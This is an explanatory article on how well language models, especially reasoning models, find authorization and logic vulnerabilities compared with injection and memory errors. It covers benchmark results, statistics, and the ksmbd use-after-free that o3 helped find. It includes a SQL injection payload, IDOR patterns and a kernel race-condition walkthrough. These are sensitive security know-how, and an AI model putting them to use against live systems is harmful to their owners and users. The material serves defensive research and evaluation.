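# Do reasoning models narrow the gap on logic and authorization vulnerabilities?

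## Logic flaws, authorization flaws and reasoning models

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker read, change or disrupt something the software should protect. For a long time, finding such flaws in source code took either a skilled reader or a program that compared the code with fixed rules. Large language models now do this work too, and the models that reason at length before answering, which companies began to release in 2024, do it much better than earlier ones. Many vulnerabilities have a recognisable form, so a reader who has seen many examples can spot new ones. Others look like ordinary code and are flaws only because they allow something the application's developers did not want to allow. Whether reasoning has helped as much with this second group is a separate question.

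Security researchers distinguish a particular flaw from the kind of mistake behind it. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a component that somebody can exploit, and a weakness as a condition that can contribute to a vulnerability. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the standard list of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which contained 956 weaknesses in October 2026 according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Each weakness has a number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection and CWE-416 for use-after-free, a memory error.

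### Two routes in one invoicing application

The two functions below show the difference between the two groups. They simplify an example that *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated searches for access-control flaws, uses for the same purpose. Each function is a route, meaning a web address and the code that responds to requests for it. The application stores invoices for many customers, and both routes reject anyone who has not logged in.

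```python
# Route A: search my invoices
@app.get("/invoices/search")
@login_required
def search():
    term = request.args["term"]
    return db.execute(
        f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE account_id = {current_user.id} "
        f"AND memo LIKE '%{term}%'")

# Route B: show one invoice
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show(number):
    return Invoice.query.filter(Invoice.id == number).first()
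```

Route A builds a database query by pasting the customer's search term into a string. A customer who types `' OR 1=1 --` closes the quotation mark early, adds a condition that is always true, and turns the rest of the line into a comment. The database then returns every customer's invoices. This is SQL injection, and the fix is to pass the search term separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as text. No developer wants search text to rewrite the query, so the violated rule is the same in every program. Many instances therefore look alike, which makes injection the standard example of a pattern-rich class.

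Route B takes a number from the web address and returns the invoice with that number. A customer who owns invoice 1041 can type 1042 and read someone else's. This is an insecure direct object reference (IDOR, CWE-639), in which a request names another user's object and the application does not check that the caller may use it. The fix is to also require that the invoice's account match the caller's. The route is flawed because invoices in this application have owners. Duarte and colleagues point out that the same route would be correct in an application where customers share their invoices.

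Fixing the first kind of mistake does not fix the second. The example in MITRE's *CWE-639* is also an invoice query, written in a form that prevents injection, but it still returns any invoice to anyone who requests it. Its developer had assumed that users would choose only from the on-screen list of their own invoices. Safe and unsafe code can also look very similar. *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), by Semgrep, which makes a code-scanning tool, compares two routes that both look up a user by number. One returns the whole record, including the user's home address and passport number. The other has no flaw because it returns only a username and an email address, which Semgrep stipulates are public in this application.

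Authentication, such as a login, establishes who the caller is, while authorization decides what that caller may do. Duarte and colleagues write the authorization policy as a relation, `permitted(user, resource)`, which is true when the user may act on the resource. An application has an authorization vulnerability, also called broken access control, when it accepts a request for which the relation is false.

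That happens when the check is absent, as in route B, or when it tests the wrong user, object, role or scope. Semgrep gives an example of the second kind, an invoice route where the caller supplies both an organisation's number and an invoice's number. The code confirms that the invoice belongs to the organisation but not that the caller does, so an attacker only has to supply a matching pair. Indico, an open-source application for managing conferences, had a real bug in which the check tested the wrong user. One function received the caller in a variable called `user`, overwrote it with the account the caller had asked to see, and then tested whether `user` had the right to modify `user`. The test always succeeded, so any user could view any other user's account information.

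A reader who only confirms that a check is present would have passed both. To judge whether the check is correct, the reader needs to know the policy, which is seldom written down. MITRE describes it as generally implicit, reflected in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. Mistakes here can cause serious harm. In November 2025, an access-control flaw in OpenReview, which many machine-learning conferences use for peer review, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions.

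### What static analysis can trace

Static analysis examines code without running it. Its usual method for finding injection flaws is taint analysis, which GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* (2023) explains. Someone first lists the sources, where outside data enters a program, and the sinks, the operations that are dangerous if they receive that data in raw form. The tool marks data from a source as tainted and follows it through the code. If the program pastes a tainted search term into a longer string, the tool marks the new string too, whereas simple data-flow tracking would lose the trail because the string is a new value. Functions that clean the data, called sanitizers, remove the mark. When marked data reaches a sink, the tool reports a finding. In route A, the source is `request.args`, the sink is `db.execute`, and the path between them is two lines long. A specialist can write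 that rule once for a programming language and its libraries, and it will also work on applications written later.

Route B also has a path from the request to the database, and that path is legitimate because the route's purpose is to look up a record by its number. A tool could report every such lookup, but it would overwhelm its users with harmless ones, and the ownership check that makes a lookup harmless may be in another file. Taint analysis establishes that a value came from outside. It has no rule for ownership because ownership is not a property of the path. According to *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), a study of broken access control in web applications, an authorization analysis must also establish whose value it is.

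This limit has exceptions. Common analyzers include authorization rules that look for a particular web framework's usual guard, although finding the guard does not show that it is the right one for the object behind it. *MOCGuard* (2025) looks for missing owner checks in Java web applications by starting from the database. According to Semgrep, a team that knows its own access rules can write them into the tool. Each approach uses a notion of ownership, supplied or inferred, that taint analysis lacks. MITRE nevertheless rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis for IDOR as "High". That rating deserves some caution because the accompanying text describes only the search for paths from sources to sinks, in the same words that MITRE uses for use-after-free.

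### Workflow flaws and memory errors

Suppose the invoicing application also has a route that marks an invoice as paid and releases the goods. A customer calls it on their own invoice before the bank has confirmed the payment. `permitted(user, resource)` is true because the customer is allowed to access that invoice, so the company releases the goods without confirmed payment. This is a business-logic vulnerability, in which ordinary operations break a rule particular to one application, here a rule about the order of steps. The relation cannot express the mistake because it doesn't include what happened before the request.

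OWASP, a non-profit organisation for application security, gives examples of logic flaws in *Business logic vulnerability*. In one, a business hands over a product before verifying the transaction. In another, a company requires a person to review transactions above $2,000 but has a process that lets them through without review. MITRE's *CWE-841* covers logic flaws in which an application does not make its users perform the required steps in the required order. MITRE also notes that researchers have studied the classification of business logic flaws too little, although attackers exploit them often.

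Business-logic flaws and authorization flaws overlap. OWASP complains that people use "business logic" for anything a scanner cannot find. MITRE discourages the term in its own entries, and its *CWE Grouping* for business-logic errors includes IDOR, an authorization flaw. A workable division is to call a flaw an authorization flaw if it concerns who may act on what, and a business-logic flaw if it concerns order, repetition, amounts or state. Some flaws still fit both definitions, such as MITRE's example for CWE-841, in which a file server lists a directory's contents for a user who has skipped the login step and has no right to see the directory.

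A use-after-free (CWE-416) is a memory error, found in languages such as C, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released. By then, the memory may hold something else. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-416*, a program releases a block of memory when an error occurs and later passes the same block to the function that logs the error. Attackers can sometimes use such a mistake to take control of the machine. Using released memory is an error in every C program, whatever the program is for, and in that respect use-after-free resembles injection. Some instances are still hard to see because the release and the later use may be far apart, or in two threads that run at the same time. MITRE's list of known cases includes many of that sort.

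### What a reasoning model does differently

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. An ordinary model given route B and the question "is this safe?" begins its answer at once. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps first. In the usual training method, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. On route B, the model might identify the caller, look up what an invoice record contains, find that another route filters by the record's account field, and conclude that route B should too. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a long chain gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. The model can also correct a mistaken step later in the chain.

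Developers can often set the length of the chain. A thinking budget limits the number of tokens the model may use before it answers, and some companies offer named effort levels instead. Semgrep's test, for instance, included OpenAI's o4-mini at "high" reasoning.

Repeated sampling also uses more computation, but it adds more attempts, whereas a longer chain of reasoning changes what happens within a single attempt. A model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model has a 10 percent chance of finding a certain flaw in each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The model is no better at the task than before, and someone has to sort through the wrong answers from all ten attempts.

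Longer reasoning and repeated attempts don't give a model new facts about the application. If nothing in the code or its documentation indicates whether customers share invoices, the model can only guess at the policy.

### Measuring a search for vulnerabilities

Recall and precision measure how well a search went. Suppose the invoicing application contains 10 real vulnerabilities and a tool files 20 reports, 6 of which each identify a different real vulnerability. Recall is the share of the real vulnerabilities that the tool reports, here 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 6 out of 20, or 30 percent. The other 14 reports are false positives. For IDOR, a typical false positive is a report about a route that returns deliberately public data, or one whose ownership check is in a file the tool did not read.

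Precision or recall alone can be misleading. If 10 of the application's 200 routes each had one vulnerability, a tool that reported every route would have 100 percent recall and 5 percent precision, but the developers would learn nothing from it. Measuring recall also requires a list of the real vulnerabilities. Nobody has a complete list for production software, so researchers usually measure recall against the flaws that people have already found. Semgrep uses "true positive rate" to mean precision, while many statisticians use it to mean recall.

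These numbers depend on both the model and its scaffold, the software that controls what code the model sees, in what order, and what happens to its answers. One scaffold might give the model access to the whole repository and prompt it to find IDORs. Another might first list the routes and start a fresh session for each. The same model can score very differently under the two, so a comparison that changes both the model and the scaffold cannot show which made the difference.

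Some scaffolds include an oracle, an automatic check that a vulnerability has been triggered. Good oracles exist for memory errors. AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a C or C++ program as it compiles, reports a use-after-free when it happens, provided that some input makes the program run the faulty code. A scaffold with such an oracle can test all 20 reports and keep only those that produce a memory error. The IDOR in route B triggers no such error, because the server returns a well-formed invoice, just as it does for the rightful owner. A test program can log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and check whether it arrives, but someone must first specify that the invoice is private.

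## Whether there is a gap, and what narrowing it would mean

Reasoning can narrow the gap only if language models were worse at logic and authorization flaws to begin with. Taint analysis is worse at these flaws, but language models analyze code differently, and early measurements show less evidence of the same weakness than one might expect.

### What researchers measured in 2024

One early result is consistent with such a gap. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built 15 test websites with one vulnerability each. They gave GPT-4 a browser, a terminal and six public documents about web attacks, and let it attack each site five times without telling it what to look for. GPT-4 succeeded every time against a simple SQL injection. It failed all five times at the authorization bypass, which required stealing session tokens and altering hidden page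 elements to act as an administrator. It succeeded at least once on each of the other five medium-difficulty sites.

GPT-4 also failed all five times on a SQL injection that needed an unusual input, so its best and worst results both came from the same weakness class. Fang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did well on simple SQL injection because tutorials use it so often that the training data would have contained many examples. If so, GPT-4 might also do well on an authorization attack that was common in its training data. The experiment had only one or two sites per class, so it cannot separate the effect of a flaw's class from the effect of its difficulty.

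Other researchers showed models a piece of code and asked whether it was vulnerable. They usually scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of vulnerable samples and the share of safe samples that the model labels correctly. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (2023, revised 2024), Khare, Dutta and colleagues tested 16 models on 5,000 samples of Java, C and C++. On code from real Java projects, the best score for SQL injection was 70 percent. Four models exceeded 60 percent on incorrect authorization (CWE-863), where the code contains a faulty check. No model did well on missing authorization (CWE-862). Khare and colleagues explain that a reader can often judge an existing check from the function that contains it, but a check that seems to be missing may be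 in another function that the model never saw.

The models had the same problem with memory errors. One model reached 89 percent on out-of-bounds writes in Java, where the mistake was usually a visibly bad array index. In real C and C++ code, which relies on data structures defined elsewhere, no model exceeded 60 percent on out-of-bounds reads or writes. The models in this study did better on flaws visible within a single function than on flaws that require seeing more of the program. The latter include many memory errors as well as many authorization flaws.

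Models could also fail when the function contained the information they needed. *To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on 386 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the repaired version of each. Overall balanced accuracy was between 50 and 55 percent. The paper reports separate results for five classes of vulnerability, all memory or integer errors, including use-after-free, and no model reached 60 percent on any of them. Models did little better on simple teaching examples of about 25 lines, scoring from 42 to 67 percent. Steenhoek and colleagues then read 300 responses by hand and found that half of the explanations of array-bounds or null-pointer checks were wrong.

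Correct answers could also be fragile. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) changed names in the code or added library functions, and GPT-4 then gave wrong answers in 17 percent of cases. None of the eight classes in their hand-written tests involved authorization, so the results cannot show a gap in either direction. They suggest, however, that models partly relied on surface features even for the flaws that should have been easiest to recognise.

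*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that earlier evaluations underestimated the models by withholding the surrounding code. With that context, the models did better than chance but remained weaker on access control (CWE-284) and on CWE-707, the broad category that includes injection.

The research of that period therefore shows that models did badly on most kinds of flaw, especially missing checks. Few of these studies tested authorization. Steenhoek and colleagues found that many errors arose because models failed to reason correctly through several steps, and they named two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, as a promising approach.

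### Semgrep's test on eleven applications

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (September 2025) is a larger test of whole applications, and its results partly reverse the expected order. Semgrep ran two coding agents, which are models in a scaffold that lets them search files and run commands, on 11 open-source Python web applications with more than 800,000 lines of code in total. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini at high reasoning. Each agent searched each application once for each of six weakness classes. Semgrep's researchers reviewed all 445 resulting reports by hand and tested most of them on running software, especially those about access control.

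The six classes were IDOR, SQL injection and four others:

- Auth bypass means getting past a login or permission check.
- Path traversal uses a manipulated file name to reach files outside the intended folder.
- Server-side request forgery (SSRF) makes the server send a request to an address the attacker chooses.
- Cross-site scripting (XSS) runs an attacker's script in another user's browser.

The table gives the number of correct reports out of all reports.

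| Weakness class | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Codex (o4-mini) |
|---|---:|---:|
| IDOR | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Auth bypass | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| SSRF | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| XSS | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 (0%) |
| All six | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

Claude Code did best on IDOR, an authorization flaw, and worst on SQL injection, which follows recognizable code patterns. Semgrep explains that the agents lost track of data as it moved between functions and files, for example from the server's code to a component in the browser. They also overlooked code that had already made the data safe. For IDOR, Claude Code sometimes proposed a fix modelled on permission checks elsewhere in the same application. Its IDOR mistakes were different, and Semgrep later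 linked them to checks that were spread over several files or applied by the web framework.

Codex showed the opposite pattern. It did best on path traversal and SSRF, which both require tracing outside data to a dangerous operation, and it found no real IDOR. The difference between the agents is clearer when the classes are combined. Claude Code was right in 16 percent of its reports on the two access-control classes and 13 percent of its reports on the four data-tracing classes, compared with 12 and 22 percent for Codex.

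Claude Code's 22 percent on IDOR is weak evidence because it depends heavily on one application, where all ten of its IDOR reports were correct. In the other ten applications, 3 of its 49 IDOR reports were correct, or 6 percent, about the same as its result for SQL injection. Codex's zero is equally weak evidence because it filed only five IDOR reports. If each report had a 22 percent chance of being correct, all five would still be wrong 29 percent of the time.

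When Semgrep repeated the IDOR search three times on one application, it got 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. The table's numbers come from single runs, so a repeat could change how the classes rank.

Semgrep sells a scanner that combines static analysis with language models, so it benefits commercially from a finding that models alone trace data poorly. Two months after the study, *Catching IDORs, Broken Authorization, and Other Logic Issues with Semgrep AI-Powered Detection* (Moxon, 2025) advertised better results on IDOR and business-logic flaws than methods that use only a language model. *Finding logic and auth vulns with AI* (Buchanan, 2026), a Semgrep sales talk, cited the study for the claim that "AI models detect logic vulns better, but perform poorly on taint style issues". The table does not support a claim that broad, because Codex showed the opposite pattern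 and none of the six classes covered business-logic flaws such as skipped workflow steps. Semgrep did publish the counts that contradict its slide, which makes the original study more useful than the slide.

### Correct reports and missed vulnerabilities

The "true positive rates" in Semgrep's table are precision figures, so they cannot measure how many vulnerabilities an agent missed. Semgrep acknowledges that it could not measure this in these applications.

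Precision also depends on how common a flaw is, so it can differ between two weakness classes that a reviewer detects equally well. Suppose a hypothetical reviewer catches 80 percent of real flaws and wrongly flags 4 percent of safe code in every class, and an application has 1,000 places where a flaw could occur. If 20 of them have an IDOR, the reviewer files 16 correct reports and about 39 false ones, for a precision of 29 percent. If only 5 have a SQL injection, the reviewer files 4 correct reports and about 40 false ones, for a precision of 9 percent.

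Something like this may have happened in Semgrep's test. Popular web frameworks build database queries safely by default, so mature applications may contain few SQL injections to find. Semgrep's prompt probably added to the false positives. For every class and every application, Semgrep told the agent that somebody had already reported several vulnerabilities of that kind and asked it to find them all. If an application had no SQL injection, the agent could satisfy that prompt only by reporting something harmless. Some of Claude Code's false positives were suggestions to rewrite queries that were already safe.

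Later tests against lists of known flaws show that a model can have high precision and low recall. Semgrep (2026) compared its own product with Anthropic's Mythos model, running in Claude Security, on four code repositories. On IDOR, 80 percent of Mythos's reports were correct, but it found only 14 percent of the known flaws. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models on 26 small, deliberately vulnerable Python applications. xAI's Grok 4.20 Reasoning had the highest precision, at 93 percent, but found 26 percent of the vulnerabilities.

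Pellew and Raza also report 95 percent recall for language models on SQL injection and 83 percent on command injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of an operating-system command. The tests used different models, scaffolds and software from the one in which Mythos scored 14 percent on IDOR, so the large difference between the results means little, though it is in the expected direction. Pellew and Raza write that language models also excel at logic-level and authentication flaws, but give no recall figures for those classes. They are a vendor too, and their own scanner came first on their preferred score.

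### What counts as narrowing

Even with good recall figures for both kinds of flaw, before and after some improvement in the models, researchers could disagree about whether the gap had narrowed. For example, suppose recall rises from 60 to 90 percent on pattern-rich flaws and from 20 to 40 percent on logic flaws.

| Measure | Before | After | The gap becomes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Difference in recall | 40 points | 50 points | wider |
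| Ratio of recalls | 3 | 2.25 | narrower |
| Ratio of shares missed | 2 | 6 | wider |

The ratio of recalls falls because recall doubles on logic flaws but grows by only half on pattern-rich flaws. The difference in points rises because recall gains 30 points on pattern-rich flaws and only 20 on logic flaws. The last row compares the share of flaws the models miss, which falls from 40 to 10 percent for pattern-rich flaws but only from 80 to 60 percent for logic flaws.

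The last row matters most to a team defending an application. If the application has 100 flaws of each kind, the models at first miss 120 flaws, of which 80 are logic flaws. After the improvement they miss 70, of which 60 are logic flaws. The team is much safer than before, but the share of missed flaws that are logic flaws has risen from 67 to 86 percent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool finds twice as many logic flaws as last year's, even though the tool's detection rate for logic flaws has fallen further behind its rate for the other kind.

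The difference in points is the plainest measure for the claim that reasoning narrows the gap. On that measure, the claim is true only if reasoning adds more points of recall on logic flaws than on pattern-rich ones:

`change in gap = (gain on pattern-rich flaws) − (gain on logic flaws)`

In the example, this is 30 − 20 = 10, so the gap widens by 10 points. A negative result would mean the gap narrowed. Equal gains leave it unchanged, even if both are large.

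This measure is weaker when recall is already high. Suppose a later model raised recall from 90 to 98 percent on pattern-rich flaws and from 40 to 55 percent on logic and authorization flaws. The gap would shrink from 50 to 43 points, partly because recall on pattern-rich flaws could rise by at most 10 points. Reports of a narrower gap should therefore give all four recall figures.

Recall has to be reported with precision, because a tool that flags everything would show no gap in recall. Longer reasoning could have a milder version of this effect if it made a model more willing to report doubtful cases. Recall on logic flaws would go up, but developers would spend hours on false alarms.

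### What a fair test needs

Testing whether reasoning narrows the gap requires comparing the same model with more and less reasoning, for instance at two thinking budgets. Comparing an old model with a new one also changes the training data and much else. In Pellew and Raza's results, Grok 3 found 20 percent of the vulnerabilities and Grok 4.20 Reasoning found 26 percent, with higher precision. Reasoning may account for some of the difference, but so may the other changes between the two versions.

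The scaffold and the number of attempts have to stay the same too. Semgrep's comparison changed the model and the scaffold together, so its results do not show why Claude Code did better on IDOR and Codex did better on path traversal. It also did not vary the amount of reasoning, so it cannot be used to tell whether reasoning narrowed the gap.

Even with the scaffold fixed, a tester must decide how much computing the model may use. A longer chain of reasoning costs more, and the same money could pay for extra attempts with short chains. Comparing the two would show whether long reasoning achieves anything that repeated short attempts do not. Time limits can also distort the results. In Pellew and Raza's test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 19 of the 26 applications, and their main score counts every vulnerability in an unfinished application as missed. Under that rule, a tester could mistake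 slowness for poor judgement.

A test should draw both kinds of flaw from the same applications and choose examples that need similar amounts of code to recognise. Otherwise it might compare a SQL injection contained in two lines with an ownership check spread over four files, and the effect of spreading code across files would look like a difference between weakness classes. Khare and colleagues' results on missing authorization show how easily this happens.

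A test also needs enough flaws of each kind. If a model finds 8 of 20 logic flaws, its measured recall is 40 percent, but its recall on similar flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. A range that wide would hide most changes in the gap. Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from testing on so few flaws.

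Someone also has to decide which routes are vulnerable, and this is harder for authorization than for injection. Pellew and Raza applied the standards of production software to all 26 applications, so they counted an interface without authentication as vulnerable even if its developer had omitted it on purpose. That makes the labels consistent, but it replaces each application's own policy with a general rule. A model can then do well on missing authentication without inferring what the application was meant to allow.

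Finally, the software should not be in the model's training data. Pellew and Raza think some or all of their 26 applications probably were, since the code is public. They included 120 pieces of safe code that looks suspicious, to catch models that have only memorized that a file is vulnerable. This would not catch a model that has memorized the exact flaw. Semgrep avoided well-known teaching applications for this reason and describes its test set as uncontaminated, but its 11 applications were popular open-source projects, so the training data probably included much of their code, if not the undisclosed flaws. Such exposure could help more with logic flaws than with injection, because the training data may include documentation of who is supposed to see what.

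## The ksmbd flaw found with o3: a memory error that took reasoning about sessions

In May 2025, Sean Heelan reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. The flaw is a use-after-free, so it breaks a rule that is the same in every C program. But noticing it requires working out how two network connections can share one login. The case is therefore relevant to whether a flaw's class indicates how much reasoning it takes to find.

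Heelan, a security researcher, had been auditing ksmbd, a part of the kernel, by hand. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, he used the flaws he had already found as a quick test of the model. A script sent o3 the same text 100 times and saved the answers. The model could not search for files or run code.

### Two connections and one session

ksmbd is a file server that runs inside the Linux kernel. It implements SMB, the protocol that Windows computers use to share files over a network. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a memory error there can do more damage than the same error in an ordinary program.

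When a client logs in, ksmbd creates a session, a record of the login that lasts across many requests. The session's `sess->user` field holds the memory address of a second record, which describes the user. Functions that check who is making a request use that address to find the user's record.

A client can open a second connection and bind it to the session it already has. In a *ksmbd* patch, Namjae Jeon explains that Windows clients open several channels this way and that the session should last until all of them have closed. ksmbd handles requests in concurrent threads, so threads serving different connections can use the same user record at the same time.

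The flaw that o3 found has the number CVE-2025-37899. (A CVE number identifies one vulnerability, whereas a CWE number identifies a class.) It is in the function that logs a user off, which contained these lines:

```c
if (sess->user) {
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);
    sess->user = NULL;
}
```

The second line releases the user record. The third replaces its address with NULL, a value meaning that there is no record. Before this point, the function waits for other requests on its own connection to finish, but it does not wait for requests on any other connection bound to the session. The following order of events is therefore possible:

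| Step | Thread on the first connection | Thread on the second connection |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | | Starts a request to write a file |
| 2 | Starts a logoff and waits for its own connection | Is still working |
| 3 | Releases the user record | Is still working |
| 4 | | Follows `sess->user` into released memory |
| 5 | Sets `sess->user` to NULL | |

If the second thread reads the field after step 5, it finds NULL, which causes a crash instead of a use-after-free. To avoid freeing a session that is still in use, ksmbd counts the requests using it and keeps it in memory until the count reaches zero. It kept no such count for the user record.

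Heelan's *ksmbd* patch (2025) for this flaw, which the kernel's developers accepted on 25 April, only deletes the lines above. Logging off no longer releases the user record. Instead, ksmbd releases it when it destroys the session that the count protects. Oracle's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) rates the flaw's impact as low and its attack complexity as high.

### The flaw that Heelan already knew

Heelan's test used a related flaw, CVE-2025-37778, which he had found himself. A client with a valid session can log in again on that session. If it does so through Kerberos, a system for logging in across a network, ksmbd releases the old user record and then calls a function that should install a new one. That function can return early without doing so. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025), the calling code then uses the old address, which now points to released memory.

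Heelan considered this flaw neither trivial nor very complicated. A reader has to work out how a session becomes valid, notice that the second function can return without a new record, and find other code that still uses the old one. He thought he could explain the whole code path to a colleague in ten minutes, with little background on the rest of the kernel.

The kernel's developers accepted Heelan's first *ksmbd* patch for this flaw on 15 April 2025, the day before OpenAI released o3. This rules out a common objection to tests on open-source code, that the model could have learned about the flaw from the published fix.

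### What Heelan gave the models

For the main test, Heelan supplied about 3,300 lines of code, or 27,000 tokens. They included the function that handles login requests, the functions it calls to a depth of three, and the code that receives requests, passes them to the right function and closes connections. He chose this method because an automated tool could prepare the code for every other SMB command in the same way. But he chose a depth of three because he already knew the flaw and had to go that far to include everything relevant to it. A tool searching for unknown flaws would have to guess the depth, and would sometimes leave out necessary code or include far more than necessary.

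Heelan's instructions also narrowed the task. In *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, he told the model to look for dangling pointers (addresses of freed memory) that lead to use-after-free errors. He also told it to check every condition along the path to a suspected flaw, and to report nothing rather than something hypothetical. In a background note, *ksmbd_explainer.prompt*, he described ksmbd's parts and what an attacker could control, and mentioned that ksmbd may process requests concurrently. Heelan compared writing his instructions to saying a prayer, and he had not tested whether they helped.

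He ran o3 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 100 times each on this code. He then ran o3 another 100 times on a larger body of code, described below.

| Model | Lines of code | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | about 3,300 | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 3,300 | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 3,300 | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | about 12,000 | 1 of 100 |

In the first test, Heelan reports that o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and no flaw in 66, and that 28 reports were false positives. These figures add up to 102, two more than the 100 runs, and he does not explain the difference. He counts runs for the first two figures and reports for the third, so perhaps a few runs produced more than one report. By the published figures, 8 of o3's 36 reports were correct, a precision of 22 percent.

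### What 8, 3 and 0 can establish

Heelan describes the result as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7. The ratio of 8 to 3 falls in that range, but the counts are too small to show that o3 was better.

Together, o3 and Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 11 of 200 runs, split 8 to 3. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the models were equally good and the 11 successes fell at random among the runs. That probability is about one in five (p ≈ 0.2). Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real.

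The comparison with Sonnet 3.5 is much firmer. If the two models were equally good, the chance that all 8 successes fell among o3's 100 runs would be

`100/200 × 99/199 × 98/198 × … × 93/193 ≈ 0.0034`

Doubling this, to allow for an equally extreme result in Sonnet's favour, gives p ≈ 0.007. The difference between the two Claude models, 3 versus 0, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25).

Both estimates are also imprecise. At 95 percent confidence, o3's true success rate on this task could be from about 4 to 15 percent, and Sonnet 3.7's from about 1 to 9 percent. If the true rates were 8 and 3 percent, a tester would need more than 300 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

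These figures all concern a single flaw, so they don't show how o3 performs on other use-after-free errors or on anything else.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models came from different companies. Sonnet 3.7 can work with or without a long chain of reasoning, and Heelan does not say which mode he used. He noticed that o3's answers resembled finished bug reports, while Sonnet 3.7's resembled a work log. In *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, an online discussion of the experiment, a commenter called KTibow suggested that Heelan had probably not given Sonnet 3.7 separate space to think, so it mixed its working with its report. If so, part of o3's lead might come from the setting used for Sonnet 3.7 and not from the model.

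### The new flaw among the other answers

Heelan next tried a simpler method of choosing code, giving o3 the functions for all SMB commands at once. Together with the code for managing connections, this came to about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. With this input, o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs.

A fall from 8 to 1 would be fairly unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.035), so the evidence that extra code hurt o3 is stronger than the evidence that o3 beat Sonnet 3.7. Heelan had expected something like this, because models tend to do worse as their input grows. The result also shows how much a score can depend on a choice unrelated to the flaw's class, since the model and the flaw were the same in both tests.

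While reading the other answers from this second test, Heelan found a report of the logoff flaw, which he had not known about. He does not say whether any other run reported it. Willison (2025) says in a widely read summary, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, that o3 found the new flaw in 1 of 100 runs, but Heelan gives that figure for the known flaw. If the true rate for the new flaw was also 1 percent, another 100 runs would have had a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it.

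The discovery therefore depended on both repeated sampling and the person reading the answers. Heelan puts the ratio of correct to incorrect reports at about 1 to 50, and he had no oracle to help sort them. He was unusually well prepared to find the correct one because he knew this code and this field. Jeon, in another *ksmbd* patch, credits him with reporting an earlier use-after-free in sessions with several connections. A less experienced reader might have dismissed the correct report along with the others.

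### A fix that left the flaw open

o3's report also exposed a mistake in Heelan's work. His patch of 15 April for the known flaw had added one line, which set `sess->user` to NULL immediately after ksmbd released the record. This is a common remedy, since later code can check for NULL and avoid the released memory. The logoff function already contained that line, however, and was still vulnerable. When Heelan read o3's explanation, he saw that his patch had the same gap. A thread on another connection could use the record after its release but before the field changed.

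The kernel's developers accepted a second fix, and OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025) lists the remaining problem as a separate vulnerability. Heelan had exploited the same property of shared sessions in an earlier ksmbd flaw, but he did not think of it when he wrote the patch.

He then went back to o3's reports on the known flaw. Some proposed the same inadequate fix he had, while others pointed out that it would fail because two connections can share a session. The example he published, *o3_finds_CVE-2025-37778.txt*, is one of the weaker reports. It recommends setting the field to NULL, then suggests that keeping the old record until a new one exists would be even better. Neither change would protect a thread that was already using the old record.

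The better reports are good evidence that o3 could analyze shared state, since the usual advice for a use-after-free would have led it to the wrong fix. But o3 was inconsistent, as its reports varied even though the code and instructions were identical in every run. Heelan says o3 could "in theory" have led him to a better patch, but he doubts he would have read every report carefully enough to notice.

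### Reasoning or resemblance

Whether o3 found the logoff flaw by reasoning or by resemblance to flaws in its training data is open to dispute. In favour of reasoning, the logoff code looks careful. It releases a record and promptly clears the address, so a reader who only looked for releases without that step would pass it. To explain what is wrong, a reader has to combine four facts from different parts of the code:

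- A second connection can bind to an existing session.
- Each request keeps the session in memory, but not the user record.
- Logging off waits only for requests on its own connection.
- Many other functions use the user record while they work.

o3's report gives all four and puts them into an order of events that could really happen. Heelan knew of no earlier public case in which a language model had found a flaw of this nature.

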